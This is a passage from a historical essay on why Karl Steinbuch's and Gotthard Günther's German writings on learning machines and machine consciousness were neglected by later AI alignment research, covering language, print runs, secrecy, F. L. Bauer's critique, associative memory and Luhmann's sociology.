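Widrow and colleagues think that language limited Steinbuch's fame. He published his work on the learning matrix in German, so it was not widely known at first, and they say that his 1963 English paper with Piske only partly remedied this. According to the KIT-Archiv, he was a guest professor in Moscow in 1961 and at Stanford in 1964, so foreign engineers still had a fair chance to learn about the matrix.

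Steinbuch's ideas about what machines might become were harder to find in English. Widrow and colleagues call *Automat und Mensch* the world's first monograph on neural networks, but they list only its German editions, and they suggest their own English title for *Falsch programmiert*. His 1962 article on functions the designer had not thought of appeared in German, in the VDI's journal. An American could therefore read the 1963 paper's account of how a matrix recognizes a smudged letter and still not know that Steinbuch expected machines to find solutions nobody had given them.

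Language is a weaker explanation for the neglect of Günther, who arrived in the United States in 1940, became a citizen in 1948 and wrote for an American science-fiction magazine. But his main book on the subject, *Das Bewußtsein der Maschinen* ("The Consciousness of Machines"), appeared in German, in small printings. Kronthaler (2014), in *anmerkungen zu »Das Bewußtsein der Maschinen« und zu seinem Autor*, gives 3,000 copies for the first edition in 1957, 2,000 for the enlarged second edition in 1963, and 1,075 for the third in 2002. He attributes the third to the editors' enthusiasm rather than to demand. The science-fiction series with the Asimov afterword was a complete commercial failure and ended after four volumes.

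Small print runs can't explain why later alignment research neglected Steinbuch. By 1969, the paperback of *Die informierte Gesellschaft* alone had a print run about five times that of all three editions of Günther's book combined. *Falsch programmiert* and *Programm 2000* each spent several months on *Der Spiegel*'s bestseller list. A small readership doesn't rule out influence either, since Good's essay became influential despite appearing in a specialist computing series that few people outside the field would have read.

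### Secrecy and an unused machine

Secrecy kept outsiders away from some of the Karlsruhe research. A Fraunhofer institute there began holding colloquia on pattern recognition in 1970 under the patronage of the defence ministry. Aumann counts eighteen speakers, none from abroad, and blames the military connection. But the secret work concerned circuits and methods for evaluating aerial photographs, while Steinbuch went on radio and television to explain his views on the future of machines. Secrecy may have hidden mistakes that would have made people more worried about such systems, though that is speculation.

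The learning matrix's failure as a product probably did more to make people forget it. Aumann notes that universities did not teach it and industry did not use it, so students seldom came across it. Steinbuch's institute, now called ITIV, reports that its work shifted to the theory of switching systems in the early 1970s. The image-processing group split off in September 1971, and Steinbuch took leave in 1974 to write.

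However, Steinbuch's institute had, by his own count, trained about eighty doctoral engineers and twenty future professors, which is enough people to pass on an idea if they think it important. A warning about machines also doesn't depend on the success of its author's inventions; I. J. Good, for example, had never built an ultraintelligent machine.

### From cybernetics to Informatik

Kronthaler writes that after the early euphoria, cybernetics broke up into separate disciplines, shrank to the fashionable prefix "cyber-" and became a subject for historians. In West Germany, computer science became a university discipline around 1970 under the name Informatik. According to Widrow and colleagues, Steinbuch had been teaching computer science for more than a decade when Karlsruhe opened Germany's first department in 1969. But F. L. Bauer, a leading figure in the new discipline, rejected Steinbuch's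 view of machines.

Bauer (1970), in *Der Computer in unserer Welt* ("The Computer in Our World"), attacked what he called the mechanistic thesis, that machines can in principle take over all mental activity. He was giving a ceremonial lecture to the academy that Sauer had addressed eight years earlier. By Bauer's figures, a computer calculated ten million times as fast as a person and could do 500,000 multiplications for 20 pfennigs, the cost of one by hand. He insisted that computers were only faster and cheaper, not intelligent.

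Bauer pointed out that Steinbuch admitted having no proof of the thesis and only found it plausible and stimulating. He also asked where one can find the rules for becoming a Mozart. To illustrate, he presented two short pieces of music, one by the eighteenth-century composer Johann Joseph Fux and one by a computer that followed Fux's rules of counterpoint and chose the rest at random. Bauer admitted that he had picked the most interesting of the computer's pieces, because most were too boring to play.

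This is a good objection to the idea that composing is rules plus chance. It is weaker against a machine that learns from examples, which Steinbuch had proposed for tasks whose rules nobody could write down.

Like Sauer, Bauer appeals to the mathematical proof that no machine can solve certain problems. He concludes that a person can always name a problem that a given machine cannot solve, and that people are therefore superior in principle, even if they are slower.

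The logical result is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. If a machine is built to predict whether any given program will stop, a programmer can defeat it with a program that asks for the prediction about itself and then does the opposite. But writing such a program is routine, and another machine could do it. A person who can name a problem that a machine cannot solve also cannot necessarily solve it. Bauer adds that a person can contribute new ideas because a person, unlike a machine, is not a closed system, but Steinbuch would dispute exactly this.

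Even a sound proof that humans are superior to machines would not show that people could stop a machine in time, and neither would the engineers' appeals to human creativity.

Bauer's fears are about people. He describes a motoring club that automated its accounts and then required thousands of members, who had paid by transfer for years, to pay cash at a post office. He blames the people in charge for not thinking it through, and he worries that officials will increasingly hide behind the phrase "the computer has decided". If something goes wrong under a tyrant, he writes, the computer will be punished instead of the tyrant.

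Anyone who learned about computers from Bauer would have come away thinking that the mechanistic thesis was unproven and that the danger lay in human misuse. This supports the view that Informatik pushed Steinbuch's questions aside, but it is evidence about only one influential teacher. Bauer's lecture also shows that Steinbuch was hard to ignore in 1969, since it repeatedly cites the third edition of *Automat und Mensch* by page.

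The decline of cybernetics alone does not explain why later alignment research overlooked these writings, because Wiener's warning survived an especially harsh decline in the United States. Rodemann and Bailie quote Peter Cariani's judgement that by the mid-1960s the supporters of symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and symbols, controlled national funding there and "ruthlessly defunded cybernetics research". In West Germany, the defence ministry was still funding Steinbuch's work on adaptive systems.

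### American methods and German politics

The electrical engineer Wolfgang Hilberg, who in 1995 called Steinbuch an unjustly forgotten pioneer, blamed German computer scientists for this neglect. According to Aumann, Hilberg thought they expected innovations only from the United States and read only English-language work. They therefore overlooked Steinbuch's circuit, which was technically at least as good as its early American counterparts. The one-way flow of knowledge in the 1980s supports Hilberg's view.

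A 2023 Deutsches Museum volume on AI in West Germany also suggests that the field had other origins there. Its chapters cover one path to AI from particle physics, another from linguistics, and work on automated proof.

Hilberg was defending a neglected compatriot, and what he calls prejudice may often have been good sense, since American researchers had more money and more working systems. He explains why Germans did not keep Steinbuch's ideas in circulation, but not why researchers elsewhere did not discover them.

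Steinbuch's turn to the far right is a poor explanation for the neglect of his work, mainly because of the dates. KIT distanced itself from him only in November 2023, after Bostrom's and Russell's books had appeared. Its president had still welcomed guests to an event in his honour in October 2017, as ITIV's *Celebration of the 100th birthday of Karl Steinbuch* records. His politics may have put off some German readers earlier, but researchers abroad who had never heard of him could not have avoided him for that reason. Politics also does not explain the neglect of Günther, who left Germany in 1937 to follow his Jewish wife into exile.

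### No warning to pass on

Bostrom might have found little to use in these writings even if none of these obstacles had existed and he had owned good translations of everything. In his 1951 commentary on Williamson, the philosopher Günther sided with the machines against the man trying to restrain them. According to the Asimov afterword, a robot could not deny its designer. Steinbuch wrote that machine intelligence faced no insurmountable obstacle, but the passages that historians quote do not explain how people might lose control of it.

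*Das Bewußtsein der Maschinen* would not have helped alignment researchers much either. Kronthaler explains that Günther places information between material things and the self-conscious subject. For Günther, engineers can transfer mental activity to machines without any finite limit, but a machine will never fully become an "I". This view preserves something uniquely human, but it doesn't make machines safe, because a machine can pursue the wrong goal without a complete self.

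Kronthaler does find a concern with control in Günther. He reads Günther as saying that people must develop a technology that suits living beings if they are to remain its masters and not become its slaves. This concern is closer to Anders's than to Wiener's. On this reading, the danger is that people adapt themselves to their machines, and the remedy is a different kind of technology.

The absence of a warning does not fully explain why later researchers did not draw on these writings, because researchers can also develop ideas from a text or argue against it. They could have developed ideas from Steinbuch's phrase about a given scale of values. The phrase appeared in an English-titled article in *Kybernetik*, so the language barrier did not completely hide it. But it was part of a description of a circuit, and readers would probably notice the problem in it only if they already had that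 problem in mind.

### The learning matrix as a form of memory

Steinbuch's circuit did survive in the history of associative memory. An ordinary computer memory returns whatever is at a given address, whereas an associative memory returns an item when it receives something linked to that item. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) describes the learning matrix as one of the earliest models of this kind and restates it in modern terms. If *x* is a list of features and *b* a list of numbers standing for its meaning, the table of connection strengths is

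*W* = *b*₁*x*₁ᵀ + *b*₂*x*₂ᵀ + …

Each term multiplies every entry of a meaning by every entry of its features. Activating a meaning *b* then returns

*W*ᵀ*b* = (*b*₁·*b*)*x*₁ + (*b*₂·*b*)*x*₂ + …

The brackets measure how much each learned meaning overlaps with the active one. Steinbuch gave every meaning its own line, so different meanings never overlap. In the earlier example, A had the features 1010 and B had 1100. If the code for A is 10 and the code for B is 01, asking for A returns 1010. If the code for B were 11, it would overlap with A's, and asking for A would return the sum of both patterns, (2, 1, 1, 0), which matches neither letter.

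This design prevents confusion between stored items, but it also prevents similar items from merging into one strong representative. A Hopfield network links each pattern with itself and can merge similar ones. After storing many slightly different handwritten As, it may settle on a typical A that was not among them.

*Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) credits Steinbuch with the earliest work on associative memory in electronics and computer science. It describes Teuvo Kohonen's 1972 correlation matrix memory as closely related to the version of the learning matrix with graded connections. It also says that some of the devices were used in applications, a more generous account than Aumann's.

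At the 2017 celebration in Karlsruhe, Hasso Plattner, a founder of the software company SAP, gave a talk called "From the learning matrix to deep learning". The learning matrix and deep learning both store what they have learned in the strengths of connections. But deep learning uses many layers, and it learns by correcting its errors, which makes it more like Widrow's ADALINE than like the learning matrix.

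Researchers who cite Steinbuch for associative memory need only his technical papers from the early 1960s. Those papers explain how his circuit stores and retrieves patterns, so researchers can learn this without reading his forecasts about intelligent machines.

### Günther in sociology and in recent work on AI

Günther's ideas survived mainly in German sociology. Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), who described society as a system of communications, took up Günther's theory of polycontexturality, which holds that a complex reality requires several logical standpoints, each with its own true and false, and that none covers the whole. Vogd and Harth observe that Luhmann and other German scholars were more interested in this theory than in Günther's philosophy of technology.

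Luhmann borrowed Günther's term "trans-classical machine" for computers. *Transklassische maschinelle Systeme* (Hippe 2024) examines this borrowing and the gap Luhmann deliberately left for computers in his theory of society. Luhmann thought that people who ask whether computers work like consciousness, or could replace or even surpass it, pose the problem wrongly and probably play it down. He wanted to know what would happen if computers constructed their own reality and influenced minds and communication through it, while their workings remained opaque to both.

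Hippe concludes that the term is justified for systems that use machine learning and adapt to their context. These systems have a limited range of choices, so Hippe disagrees with Luhmann's view that machines operate entirely without meaning.

Luhmann's question is useful because a machine can change society without being cleverer than anyone. But he set aside whether machines could surpass people, which matters for control because supervisors will find it much harder to correct a system that can outthink them.

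Vogd and Harth argue that sufficiently complex cybernetic systems inevitably develop peculiarities that people cannot predict from outside and therefore cannot control in advance. They compare the obscure workings of an AI with the behaviour of a child who has been told to tidy its room. Their subchapter on alignment is titled "Die Erziehung der Maschinen" ("The Upbringing of Machines"). Günther had also compared his robot to a newborn child, though one that would never develop a self.

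A system can be controllable without being predictable. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room warm even if no one can predict the drafts from an open window. But this kind of control requires a good measurement and enough time to react, and people supervising a complex AI system may have neither.

In the book's introduction, Vogd and Harth give an example of a measure that stops being useful. The investment firm BlackRock uses a system called Aladdin to analyse markets. If Aladdin rates a share as overvalued, investors sell it and the price falls. Other analysts see the fall and sell too. The price then seems to confirm the rating, and nobody can tell from it whether the company was doing badly before the selling began. Unlike the negative feedback in a thermostat, this loop drives the price further down.

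Rodemann and Bailie discuss the same kind of loop under the name "performative prediction", in which a prediction changes what it predicts. One of their examples is a self-fulfilling credit score, perhaps because a low score leads to expensive loans that the borrower cannot repay. They trace this interest in feedback to Wiener, whereas Vogd and Harth come to it through Günther.
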